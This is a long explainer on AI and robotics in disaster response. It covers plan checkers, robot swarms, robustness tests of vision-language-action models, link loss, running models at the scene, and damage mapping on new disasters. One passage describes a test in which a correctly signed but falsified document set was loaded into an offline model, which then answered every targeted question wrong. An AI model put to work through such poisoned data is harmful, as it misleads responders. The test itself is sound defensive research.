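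> (not *enter* **until** *gas off*) **and** (**eventually** *search B*)

If sector B is inside the building, the checker would treat three possible plans like this:

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Close the valve, confirm that the gas is off, enter, search sector B | Accepted |
| Enter, close the valve, search sector B | Rejected at the first step, because the robot enters while the gas is on |
| Close the valve, confirm that the gas is off, enter, search sector A, leave | Rejected at the end, because the robot never searches sector B |

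The checker goes through each plan step by step, tracking whether the gas is off and whether the robot has searched sector B. It will catch steps in the wrong order every time, however plausible the language model's explanation sounds.

Suppose the valve reports "closed" but has jammed halfway. The checker records the gas as off and accepts the first plan, and the robot drives into an explosive atmosphere, even though the checker's logic worked correctly on the false information. Engineers can reduce this risk by basing "gas off" on a gas detector at the door instead of the valve's report, and by requiring a matching reading from a second detector. But the checker still depends on its sensors for all information about what is in the room.

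The translation into logic can also go wrong. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a plan that searches sector B at midnight still meets the requirement. A commander who wants it searched within half an hour needs a version of the logic that includes clock time. Someone must also link "the gas" to a particular sensor in a particular building. *GinSign* (2025) treats this linking as a separate problem from finding the sentence's logical structure. It reports that an earlier method that attempted both tasks was over 20% less accurate than the best systems that only found the structure.

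The translator does not have to be a large model. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) splits translation into questions with a fixed set of answers. On three benchmarks, the system was at least as accurate as the best language models that can run locally and used as little as a tenth of the time and energy.

### Forty robots in a simulated chemical plant

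*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines these parts in a much larger system. Temporal logic determines the orders in which tasks may be done. A language model breaks each task into subtasks using a library of earlier plans, and an optimisation program assigns the subtasks to robots. The operator can confirm or correct the result at each stage.

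In the main simulation, one operator supervised 40 flying, legged, wheeled and tracked robots at a chemical plant with fires, leaks and casualties. Over 11 minutes, the system handled 41 tasks made up of 155 subtasks. It often had to change its plans. For one gas fire, it planned to use a metal mesh, but a drone searched for two minutes without finding any. The system then switched to water. A drone found some within 35 seconds, and a ground robot applied it to the fire.

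In a harder test, the researchers compared their system with seven others. It succeeded in 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best of the others, and completed 72.6 tasks on average, compared with 31.3. In a study with 18 volunteers, the 15 without relevant expertise took 48 seconds to plan with the system and 101 seconds by hand.

People contributed a lot to these results. The operator in the main simulation made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds, most often to identify or verify what the cameras had detected. A person was therefore correcting the facts that the logic relied on. Without the human checks, the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4, and a score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9.

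Chen and colleagues then ran the system on eight real robots with three operators in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed all eight tasks in ten minutes, with about 50 operator inputs. This shows that the software can run real machines, but the conditions were easier than in a real disaster. A motion-capture system, which no disaster site has, helped the robots locate themselves. To seal a leaking tank, an operator selected a preprogrammed movement, and a legged robot pressed its foot over the hole.

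The paper lists two further limits. The system assumes that communication never fails and that a robot can perform an action such as "fetch water". The researchers call the second assumption optimistic.

### How small errors add up

A robot that performs each step reliably can still fail often over a whole mission. If a mission has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, the chance of completing it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%. The chance of success falls below half at 14 steps if each step is 95% reliable, and at 69 steps if each is 99% reliable.

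Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the assumptions behind this calculation: every step is equally reliable, the steps are independent, and the system never corrects a mistake. They then tested language models on adding up numbers from a list over many turns. Models that answered without reasoning first made more errors once the conversation contained earlier errors, so their accuracy fell faster than the formula predicts. Models that reasoned first did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps. Losing track of a list of steps is therefore no longer the main worry for the strongest models. A robot must also grip, climb and recognise things, and these steps fail much more often than additions do.

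A robot that can replan may still complete its mission after a failed step. The table shows the chance of completing ten steps if the robot can retry each step once when it notices that the step failed, assuming the second try is as likely to work as the first.

| Success per step | No second try | Robot notices half its failures | Robot notices every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
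| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

A robot that detects all its failures gains more from a second try than from raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99%. But a robot that wrongly registers a valve as closed will not try again, and no new plan can undo a step such as entering a room full of gas. Second tries also help less when the failures share a cause. Smoke that hides a door handle will probably still hide it half a minute later, so the robot may need another route or a person's help.

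*ReCoVLA* (2026) tested a robot on objects that differed from the ones it had learned to handle, such as a tomato in place of a pumpkin. The robot succeeded in 10.0% of trials without a way to recover from failures and in 53.3% with one, so even with recovery it failed almost half the time.

### Testing vision-language-action models

Most evidence about vision-language-action models comes from simulated robot arms that move household objects on a table. On LIBERO, a widely used set of such tasks, many models score above 90%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested ten models after small changes to the scenes. The score of one model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera was moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. Changes in lighting lowered it by only about 15 points.

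Instructions also had little effect on what some models did. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell to nearly zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. A robot controlled by such a model and trained on the right-hand valve might turn that valve whatever the operator said.

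Models have since improved, though unevenly. The one in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two points when the lighting, background or image noise changed, and nothing when the instruction was reworded, but it fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. *World Pilot* (2026) reports tests on a real robot arm, with tasks such as folding towels and closing containers. Its model lost no more than 20 points when the shape or position of the objects changed, while three others lost between 25 and 50.

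Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) ran the newest and most careful of these tests in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*. They took two models that each succeeded about 98% of the time on one part of LIBERO and moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres. They kept only the positions where a third model usually succeeded, so they knew the task was possible there. π0.5 still succeeded 89.5% of the time and X-VLA only 22.1%, a difference that a buyer could not have seen from the standard scores.

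Three of their other findings matter to anyone who might deploy such a model:

- The software settings can matter as much as the model. By default, π0.5 carries out 50 movements, or 2.5 seconds of motion, before it looks again. With that setting it succeeded on only 40.2% of the moved objects, and it reached 89.5% when it looked every half second. Looking more often is not always better, because in a second simulator every model did worst at its shortest interval.
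- Extra training can narrow what a model can do. After further training on one task, π0.5 still scored 100% on the standard positions, but its success on the moved objects fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. A fire service that trained a model on the valves in its own practice yard might see perfect scores there and not notice the loss.
- Irrelevant words can cause failures. Adding two ordinary words to the instruction lowered one model's success by 76 points.

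Ide and colleagues also found a flaw in LIBERO-Plus, which adds technical text about the camera and starting position to most instructions. Removing this text raised the scores of two models by up to 51.7 points. The scores of the other eight changed by no more than 8.2 points. These eight include π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, so the flaw explains little of the fragility that Fei and colleagues found in those two models.

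None of these tests involved smoke, rubble or water. If a model with a 98% score can fail because a soup can was moved a few centimetres, that score is no evidence that the model can find a bent valve in a burned building.

### Keeping language models in support roles

Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, propose not letting language models control robots at all for now. They work at a NATO research centre that tests underwater robots. Like robots at a disaster, these often have poor communications and an uncertain position. In the researchers' experience, the main difficulty during sea trials is often understanding what has gone wrong, not the lack of a planner. When a sensor drops out for a while, a process restarts and the signal weakens, the operator has to work out from scattered logs which happened first.

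A language model could put these events in order, suggest likely causes and recommend what to check before the next dive. If it is wrong, the operator loses some time. Steering a vehicle requires predictable behaviour, which Celi and colleagues think current models cannot guarantee, so they would leave control, perception and navigation to conventional software. A language model could help compare a few feasible options for replanning, but the operator and validated planning tools would make the decision. Celi and colleagues don't rule out a larger role for language models later.

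The paper bases this argument on experience and reports no experiment, but some other work supports it. *Chemist Eye* (2025) used two small vision-language models to monitor a laboratory. The models were reasonably accurate at spotting accidents and people without protective equipment. But when they had to move robots to safety and the prompt gave too little context, they sent some robots close to a possible fire. The researchers concluded that the models showed promise for alerting people but should not yet be trusted to make safety decisions on their own.

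Support roles carry risks too. Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *See Something, Say Something*, built a patrol robot that reports hazards such as a fallen person or a knife in a corridor. It was correct about 80% of the time and took about 12 seconds to raise an alert, mostly because it waited for models in the cloud. An operator who relied on it alone would miss some hazards and hear about the others late.

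Ji's and Chen's systems let a language model write the plan, which is further than Celi and colleagues would go. The disagreement is smaller than it may seem, because in both systems people review the model's plans and conventional software flies or drives the robots. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for humanoid robots, points to a similar division, in which the language model handles context and fixed monitors enforce the hard limits. The case against letting a language model control robots directly is much stronger than the case against letting it plan, because a validator and a person can both check a plan before any robot moves.

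Restricting language models to advice also has a drawback, because someone must be available to take the advice. Celi and colleagues suggest using a model on board the vehicle to choose which data to send over a weak link. If the link breaks completely, nobody receives those data, and the vehicle has to rely on conventional software designed only for situations its engineers foresaw.

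## What happens when communications fail

A robot at a disaster site may depend on both a radio or cable link to its operator and a separate internet connection from the site to cloud models and the operations centre. When Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, 95% of the mobile phone towers failed, according to *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for an offline emergency-call system. A drone pilot there could still have steered by radio, but could not have reached a cloud language model over the phone network.

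A link can also be slow, delayed or intermittent, and each problem stops different things first.

| Problem | What stops first | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| No link | Cloud models, live video, remote steering and human approval, all at once | Software on the robot or on computers at the scene |
| Slow link | Live video and image uploads | Text, positions, yes-or-no approvals |
| Delayed link | Remote steering | Cloud models, approval of actions that can wait |
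| Intermittent link | Human approval at the moment the robot needs it | Messages that software can store and send later |

During the 2025 floods in Texas, T-Mobile customers could send basic text messages through satellites, as Broadband Breakfast's *Starlink Supports Texas Flood Relief With Emergency Connectivity* reports. A drone's position, the confidence score for a sighting and the question "drop or wait?" would fit in one text. Live video needs a few megabits a second, which is too much for a text service, so the operator could still approve the drop, but without seeing the victim.

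Delay makes a robot harder to steer because the operator sees where it was a moment earlier. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, adds roughly half a second between a command and the picture that shows its effect. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers five metres in that time. Low-orbit satellites such as Starlink's add much less delay.

An intermittent link is harder to plan for than a complete loss of contact. Random delays and lost data can destabilise a drone under remote control, according to *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025). Delays can also make an approval out of date. If an operator approves a drop to a swimmer and the message arrives two minutes later, the swimmer may have drifted away and a rescue boat may be below the drone. An approval should therefore expire after a few seconds.

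### Sending 350 gigabytes

A drone team might bring back 350 gigabytes of images, according to Manzini in Data-Smart City Solutions. There are eight bits in a byte, so that is 2.8 million megabits:

> At 20 megabits a second: 2,800,000 ÷ 20 = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours
>
> At 100 megabits a second: 2,800,000 ÷ 100 = 28,000 seconds, or about 8 hours

A team that collects this much every day would never catch up at the slower speed, because the link can carry only 216 gigabytes in 24 hours.

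After Hurricane Ian in 2022, Florida's drone teams struggled to upload their data over wireless networks. *Wireless Network Demands of Data Products from Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Manzini, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teams collected 636 gigabytes on 34 missions in the first four days. They had six wireless devices, including two Starlink terminals, but at least once a day they collected data faster than the best upload speed they had measured. They tried a university 40 minutes away, but its wireless network also lacked the capacity. In the end, staff drove the data each night to an operations centre that still had a fast wired connection.

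Driving disks to their destination can move data very quickly. A car that carries 350 gigabytes on a 40-minute drive moves about 1,170 megabits a second, not counting the time to copy the files. But someone has to be free to drive, the road has to be open, and none of the data arrives until the car does. During the response to Hurricane Helene, where imagery took about a day to reach the damage model, a team carried one map directly to emergency managers. According to Manzini and colleagues, the researchers could not run the model on that map until the drone teams had gone home.

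Cameras usually compress photographs already, so compressing them much further means losing detail. The 15-megabyte Dekle Beach map would take six seconds to send at 20 megabits a second, but it was too blurred for the damage model. A detailed 7-gigabyte map from the same storm would take 47 minutes to send at that speed.

Teams can send far less data by running the model beside the drone and transmitting only the results. If an address and a damage label take 100 bytes, a list of 415 buildings, the number CLARKE processed after the two 2024 hurricanes, comes to about 40 kilobytes. Even a link of 10 kilobits a second could deliver it in about half a minute. However, recipients cannot check the labels, because the images are still on a disk in the field. Adding a 50-kilobyte picture of each building would raise the total to about 21 megabytes, which would take about eight seconds to send at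 20 megabits a second and would let recipients check any label that seems doubtful.

Satellite links help until too many people use them, because everyone under a satellite beam shares its capacity. An analysis of rural broadband described in Community Networks' *New Research* recommends further checks wherever more than six households per square mile in a beam would subscribe to Starlink. That threshold is rough because the analysis relied partly on public information. Bhosale (2025) concludes that a few terminals can transform first responders' work in a hurricane, but that it is unclear whether a whole city would benefit. Even one organisation may need more than one terminal. Manzini says his team quickly overwhelmed its Starlink capacity at Hurricane Ian.

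### Products that stop working offline

In their market survey for RAND, Jensen and colleagues found that about 78% of AI products sold for emergencies need a continuous online connection and stop working if it drops. Another 11% can tolerate brief interruptions, and only 10% can work fully offline.

Companies deliver 88% of the products as cloud services, which usually run on the company's computers. If those computers are overloaded or hit by the same storm, the product fails even if the agency's own internet connection still works. The survey suggests asking vendors what happens if the connection drops for ten minutes or for a day or more, and whether their servers are spread over several regions.

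The true share of products that work offline may be somewhat higher, because some have offline modes that their marketing does not make obvious. An agency can do without a planning tool for a night, so not every product needs to work offline, but more than half of the surveyed products are for use during the response itself.

### Running the model at the scene

The main alternative to cloud computing is to run the model on site, either on the robot or on portable hardware. The hardware's memory limits the size of the model. To save memory, engineers often round each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to four bits, or half a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes about 4 gigabytes, plus some working space, and fits on a good laptop's graphics card.

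Much larger models fit on the best portable hardware of 2026. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) describes two platforms with 128 gigabytes of memory each, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+. By the same arithmetic, either could hold a model with about 200 billion parameters, but it would run slowly because an ordinary model reads all its parameters from memory for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second, which limits a 70-billion-parameter model to about eight tokens a second and a 200-billion-parameter model to fewer than three. Some models are faster because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

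The loss of accuracy depends on the hardware. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the gap might be longer in real work. A command vehicle could power such a card, but a small robot could not. The gap is wider on less powerful hardware. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) compared small models on a Jetson Orin, an older relative of the Thor, with GPT-4o, a cloud model from 2024. GPT-4o still did best, answering about 80% of questions correctly.

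Models that run on phones do even worse. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained to answer first-aid questions without a network. The best version scored 2.51 out of 5, which is too low for advice that an injured person might follow. The version timed on a phone took about 15 seconds to complete an answer.

In the field, speed and battery life matter as much as accuracy. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) measured speed and energy use on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card, using questions about Wikipedia passages stored on the device. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) measured them on a Jetson AGX Orin, using 150 general-knowledge questions. The last column of the table shows how many answers a 100-watt-hour battery, roughly that of a large laptop, could power, based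 on the energy used per answer. It leaves out the power that the computer uses while idle.

| Hardware and model | Correct | Time per answer | Energy per answer | Answers per battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi, 3 billion parameters | 75% | 22 seconds | 174 joules | 2,100 |
| Raspberry Pi, 7 billion | 75% | 50 seconds | 399 joules | 900 |
| Jetson Orin, 8 billion | 58% | 2.5 seconds | 78 joules | 4,600 |
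| Jetson Orin, 8 billion, reasons first | 62% | 143 seconds | 4,206 joules | 86 |
| Jetson Orin, 14 billion, reasons first | 81% | 207 seconds | 2,599 joules | 139 |

The tests on the two devices used different questions, so their scores are not comparable. The tie on the Raspberry Pi is misleading because the scoring accepted any answer that contained the right phrase. Under a stricter standard that penalises padding, the larger model scored 74% and the smaller one 31%. On the Orin, the version of the 8-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering used 54 times as much energy and scored only about three points higher. The 14-billion-parameter model was much better, but a crew would wait three and a half minutes for each answer.

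A robot's computer and motors share a battery. If the battery holds 600 watt-hours and lasts 90 minutes, the robot uses 400 watts on average. Adding a computer that uses 100 watts, within the Thor's range of 40 to 130, cuts the running time to 72 minutes. Rounding the parameters more coarsely saves memory but may not save power. *LoopQ* (2026) found that coarser rounding never lowered the energy a Thor used over whole simulated tasks with vision-language-action models. The test had only ten runs per set-up, and the measured energy included the simulator's.

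Small models are more useful for sorting messages, where a person can check what they pick out. In *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026) ran seven of them on a laptop to sort 77,484 tweets. The best model was good at recognising reports of injured or dead people (F1 of 0.894) but poor at recognising requests for urgent help (0.394). Another model found 82% of these requests, but only 9% of the tweets it flagged were actually requests for urgent help.

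The researchers then had the models search 1,651 requests that people had already identified for those with enough detail to act on. One 4-billion-parameter model selected 97, including 16 of the 18 most detailed. GPT-4o produced the reference labels, which closely matched one researcher's judgement on a sample of 60 tweets.

A model cut off from the network also goes out of date and can miss a new evacuation order, as in the Alder County example. Someone can bring new documents on a memory stick, but the device needs a way to reject old or tampered ones. In tests by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, a check of only the digital signature and the files' integrity accepted both an outdated set of documents and an expired one. A stricter check of version numbers and expiry dates rejected both and took about 5 milliseconds. Neither check caught false information in a correctly signed set. After the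 researchers loaded such a set, the model got all 30 targeted questions wrong or declined to answer them, although it had answered every one correctly before.

### Hover, land, return or continue

A robot that loses contact with its operator follows its lost-link behaviour. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) sets a target for search-and-rescue drones of less than one lost command link per 100,000 hours. Radios are unlikely to meet that target among collapsed buildings, so crews should expect to lose the link and choose the behaviour carefully, because each of the four usual choices can be wrong.

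Hovering works well if a drone's link returns within seconds. But if the drone has flown behind a tall building, hovering there keeps the signal blocked. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* describes how such a drone can hover until its battery runs out and then crash.

Two drones in the *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023), the Parrot ANAFI USA GOV and the Skydio X2D, land and switch off their motors when they lose contact. Landing keeps a drone from wandering into other aircraft, but landing on a flooded street would destroy the drone and any images still on board, and landing in a crowd could injure someone.

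A drone can instead return to a stored home point, provided that point is still safe. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), a study of flaws in open-source drone software, found that the PX4 autopilot does not consistently check a new home point against no-fly zones. If a crew moves the home point to a field reserved for rescue helicopters, a drone that loses its link may fly there.

A robot that continues after losing contact may finish its task, but its findings help nobody unless it reconnects. In a preliminary run at the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge in 2021, one of Team CoSTAR's four-legged robots lost contact after ten minutes and fell 80 seconds later. It still had 22 unsent messages about objects, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025).

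Crews can combine these behaviours. A drone might hover for 20 seconds, then go back to the last place it had a signal, and land at a spot the pilot has chosen if the battery runs low. The best order depends on the site, so a factory setting is unlikely to suit every mission.

### Robots that laid their own radio network

The Subterranean Challenge was a three-year competition for robots that could search tunnels, caves and underground parts of cities, where rock and concrete block radio signals. Eight teams brought robots to the final in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. Each team had an hour to find 40 objects, including mannequins representing survivors, and report each one's position to within five metres. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots.

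CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points, and CERBERUS won because it had scored its last point earlier. The third team scored 18, and the two weakest scored 2 each. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, describe how the winning robots stayed in touch:

1. The supervisor drove a wheeled robot into the course as a radio hub. It could trail up to 300 metres of optical fibre.
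2. Two of the four walking robots carried small radio relays, each weighing 245 grams and with a two-hour battery, and dropped them when the supervisor told them to.
3. Beyond the network's range, a robot explored on its own for a set time, between 5 and 13 minutes, and stored its findings.
4. It then came back into range, sent its reports and received a new task.

The team dropped only three of its eight relays, partly because the supervisor was too busy to decide where to put them and partly because the robots managed well without contact. Tranzatto and colleagues believe that short trips worked better than long ones because the supervisor could redirect the robots more often, but they did not test this. In the two practice runs, the team scored 7 points when it let a robot leave radio range and 6 when it did not. DARPA changed the course between the runs, so the difference is weak evidence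 that leaving radio range helped.

An unreliable radio network held back CSIRO Data61's robots in an early tunnel event, and its most successful robots later worked out of range for long periods, according to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021). Relays can also fail mechanically. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) describes a robot that snapped off all its relays on a tight turn, though it was still in range and the loss had no effect.

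CERBERUS lost the use of one of its robots for much of the final because the robot got stuck out of radio range. When a moving obstacle blocked ANYmal 1's path, its software commanded it to retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked the way back too. Only the supervisor could cancel the command, and the robot was out of contact, so it stayed there, undamaged, until the hour was over. Another robot got stuck in the same way within range, and the supervisor soon sent it somewhere else.

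### Limits set before departure

The supervisor was authorized to stop ANYmal 1 but had no way to do so. If people cannot send approvals or corrections during a mission, they have to decide before the robot leaves where it may go, how long it may stay out of contact, how much battery it must keep for the return, and which actions it may take without approval. Aviation rules set further limits for drones.

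The last of these decisions, whether a machine may act while out of contact, is the hardest. Suppose a drone carrying a flotation device is about to search a flooded river, and the link may fail. If the commander forbids drops while the drone is out of contact, someone it could have helped may drown, but if drops are allowed, the device may hit a rescuer. A reasonable compromise is to allow drops only over open water, in one stretch of the river, when the drone's confidence is above a set level, and for the next 20 minutes. The commander still makes the decision, but without having seen the person in the water. A machine that is out of contact should not start a fire or open a valve, where a mistake could kill people.

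Limits chosen in advance can also be wrong. CERBERUS set its robots to report carbon dioxide at 1,500 parts per million, half the level DARPA had specified, so that they would detect a leak from farther away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to go through them while directing the other robots, and the team scored no points for 18 minutes.

Software may also fail to enforce a limit, or may not let operators set one. The CERBERUS team could not mark its own staging area as off limits, so a drone meant to explore the cave began exploring the space above the team instead, and a safety pilot had to land it. *Mission (Im)Possible* reports that drone software may not recheck a planned route after someone changes the boundaries, so a drone could follow a route that crosses the new ones. Crews can look for such faults by cutting the link during an exercise, for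 example when the drone is behind a building or after they have moved its home point.

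## Hazards and scenes the system was not trained on

Crews cannot rehearse for a hazard that nobody has foreseen the way they can rehearse for a lost link, by switching off a radio. A model will usually still return an answer for such a hazard, and its confidence score may be as high as it is for hazards it was trained on.

### Why disasters produce unfamiliar input

Past records hold few examples of extreme events. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to simulate storms that the records may lack. They slightly changed the starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm instead turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did before it struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They got similar results with four other Atlantic hurricanes.

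The climate is also moving away from the historical record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate.

Hazards can also combine. An earthquake can break gas pipes and start fires, and a flood can carry chemicals out of a factory. Buildings differ by region, so a model trained on wrecked timber houses in Florida may not recognise a collapsed concrete building in Türkiye. The response also changes the scene. Crews pile debris beside the road and cover damaged roofs with tarpaulins, and a damage model may label the pile as a collapsed house and the covered roof as intact.

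A language model can fail in unfamiliar scenes because it relies on what is usual. Samani and Atkeson describe a simulated household robot that searched for objects using a language model's knowledge of where people keep things. In one version, the language model also updated the estimates of where each object was. When the researchers placed the objects at random, this version failed in three of five trials, while versions that updated the estimates with ordinary probability calculations completed the tasks. Five trials are very few, but the result is relevant to disaster response because furniture and people are not in their usual places after an earthquake.

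*Quantum-Grassmann-Plucker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) reports that an image model correctly labelled 84.5% of undamaged buildings in disasters it had trained on, but only 56.7% in the Tuscaloosa, Alabama, tornado, which was not in its training data. It labelled about a third of the undamaged buildings there as having minor damage. At that rate, a district with 1,000 intact houses would have over 300 false reports of minor damage.

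A robot can also misjudge how other things move. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The vehicle based its safety margin on how far obstacles had strayed from their predicted paths in earlier runs. When the obstacles moved slightly faster and drifted further to the side, this margin was too small. Safety violations became frequent if the vehicle planned its route only once, at the start.

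### Damage models on new disasters

The largest recent test of whether models trained on some disasters work on others is the BRIGHT Challenge, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*. Teams received a satellite photograph from before each disaster and a radar image from after it. The second image was radar because radar works at night and through cloud. Teams trained their models on 14 disasters to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. The organisers tested the models first on other images from the same 14 disasters, then on two new ones from 2025, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

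The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and measures the accuracy of both outlines and labels. The best team on the familiar disasters scored 0.513 on those and 0.069 on the new ones. The organisers' simple model fell from 0.184 to 0.021. The winner had the best score on the new disasters, 0.182, so a buyer who chose by the familiar scores would have got a model that scored less than half as much on new disasters.

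Some of the drop has other causes. Teams could submit up to 20 times a day in the first round, which let them tune their models to that test. The new images also came from different sensors and seasons, and two disasters are a small sample. But the second-placed team's score also fell in its own trials, from 0.267 to 0.148, when it held back whole disasters instead of single images.

*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) distinguishes between how the damage looks in different disasters and what share of the buildings are damaged. In the challenge, 65% of the buildings in the wildfire images were destroyed, while 55% of those in the hurricane images were damaged but still standing.

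The share of houses destroyed affects how reliable a "destroyed" label is, even if a model recognises damage equally well everywhere. Suppose it finds 90% of destroyed houses and wrongly marks 10% of the others as destroyed. Half of its "destroyed" labels are correct in a disaster that destroys 10% of the houses, compared with 94% in one that destroys 65%. An official who learned to distrust the label in the first disaster would be wrong to distrust it in the second.

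The winning team adjusted its model to each new disaster. Its software classified the type of scene, changed the confidence thresholds to suit it, and trained the model further on the labels the model had assigned most confidently. These adjustments, along with combining several models, raised the score from 0.110 to 0.182. The adjustments need only unlabelled images, which an agency would have in a real disaster. However, a model that trains on its own labels may reinforce its mistakes, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

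A few correct labels from the new disaster also help. *BRIGHT* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, scored models by how much their damage maps overlapped with the reference maps. The best model averaged 39.4% on new disasters without any local labels and 43.2% with a small number of them, while models typically reached 48% to 52% on familiar disasters. The local labels closed less than half of the gap. Microsoft's HASTE goes further by training a new model for each scene.

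In *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026), models trained on a large mix of disasters generally transferred better than models trained only on floods in Pakistan.

### Weather models and record-breaking events

Weather models provide the best evidence that AI can handle events outside its training data. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that three AI models underestimated how often weather records were broken and by how much, but each of those models gave only a single forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, so it underestimates extremes. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes.

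Van Velthoven and colleagues compared how well four AI ensembles and the physics-based ensemble of ECMWF, the European weather centre, forecast weather records broken in 2022, using a score that counts both missed records and false alarms. For heat records two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's. For wind at the record threshold, three of them scored better, but the fourth, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse.

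The heat result is less reliable than it appears. Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which accounted for about 99% of the improvement in Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. Checked against a different reconstruction of the weather, three of the four models' forecasts were generally worse than ECMWF's at the threshold of a heat record, but mostly better for temperatures far above it. Only 28 cases were that extreme, and some may belong to the same heatwave.

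In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two operational AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, and found a more consistent advantage. Both beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat records at every forecast length, and measurements from weather stations confirmed the result.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of them. But it underestimated peak winds, and the spread of its forecasts did not match the real uncertainty. On this evidence, an emergency manager could rely on it more for deciding which coast to evacuate than for predicting how strong the wind will be.

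Damage models may transfer less well than global weather models because they are trained on far less data. Global weather models train on some forty years of weather from the whole planet, and Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a heat record in one town can resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data. For damage mapping, the teams in the BRIGHT Challenge had data from 14 disasters.

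Large pretrained image models could benefit from variety in the same way, but there is little evidence that they do. Both leading teams in the challenge started from models pretrained on general images, but no test measured how much the pretraining itself helped. Neither team had a comparable pretrained model for radar images of damage. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on satellite images, which do not settle the question either.

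### Signs that a system is out of its depth

A system given unfamiliar input can still pass the decision to a person if a signal flags the input, but each of the available signals misses some cases.

| Signal | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A close call between familiar answers, such as minor and major damage | A new hazard that resembles a familiar one |
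| Disagreement between models | Cases where the models' training left the answer open | Errors that all the models share |
| Images unlike the training data | A new sensor, season or landscape | A new share of destroyed buildings in familiar-looking images |
| A language model's judgement that something is out of place | A familiar object in a dangerous setting | Anything that the camera or the description leaves out |

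A confidence score can mislead because a model divides its confidence among the answers available to it. A model with four damage labels must give one of them to a house buried in volcanic ash, and the score may still be high. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tested a small language model that chose a robot's next action from a list of six. Before extra training, the model gave high confidence to a wrong action on every test question, so an alarm for low confidence would have caught none of these errors.

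Disagreement works better when the models differ in useful ways. Wessel and colleagues found that the temperatures in 2022's heat records exceeded every forecast in ECMWF's raw ensemble for 39–45% of records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, and every forecast in WeatherNext 2's ensemble for 9–17%. A forecaster who treated the highest forecast as the worst case would have underestimated many records. A standard statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, so correcting a physics-based ensemble can prevent most of these misses without AI.

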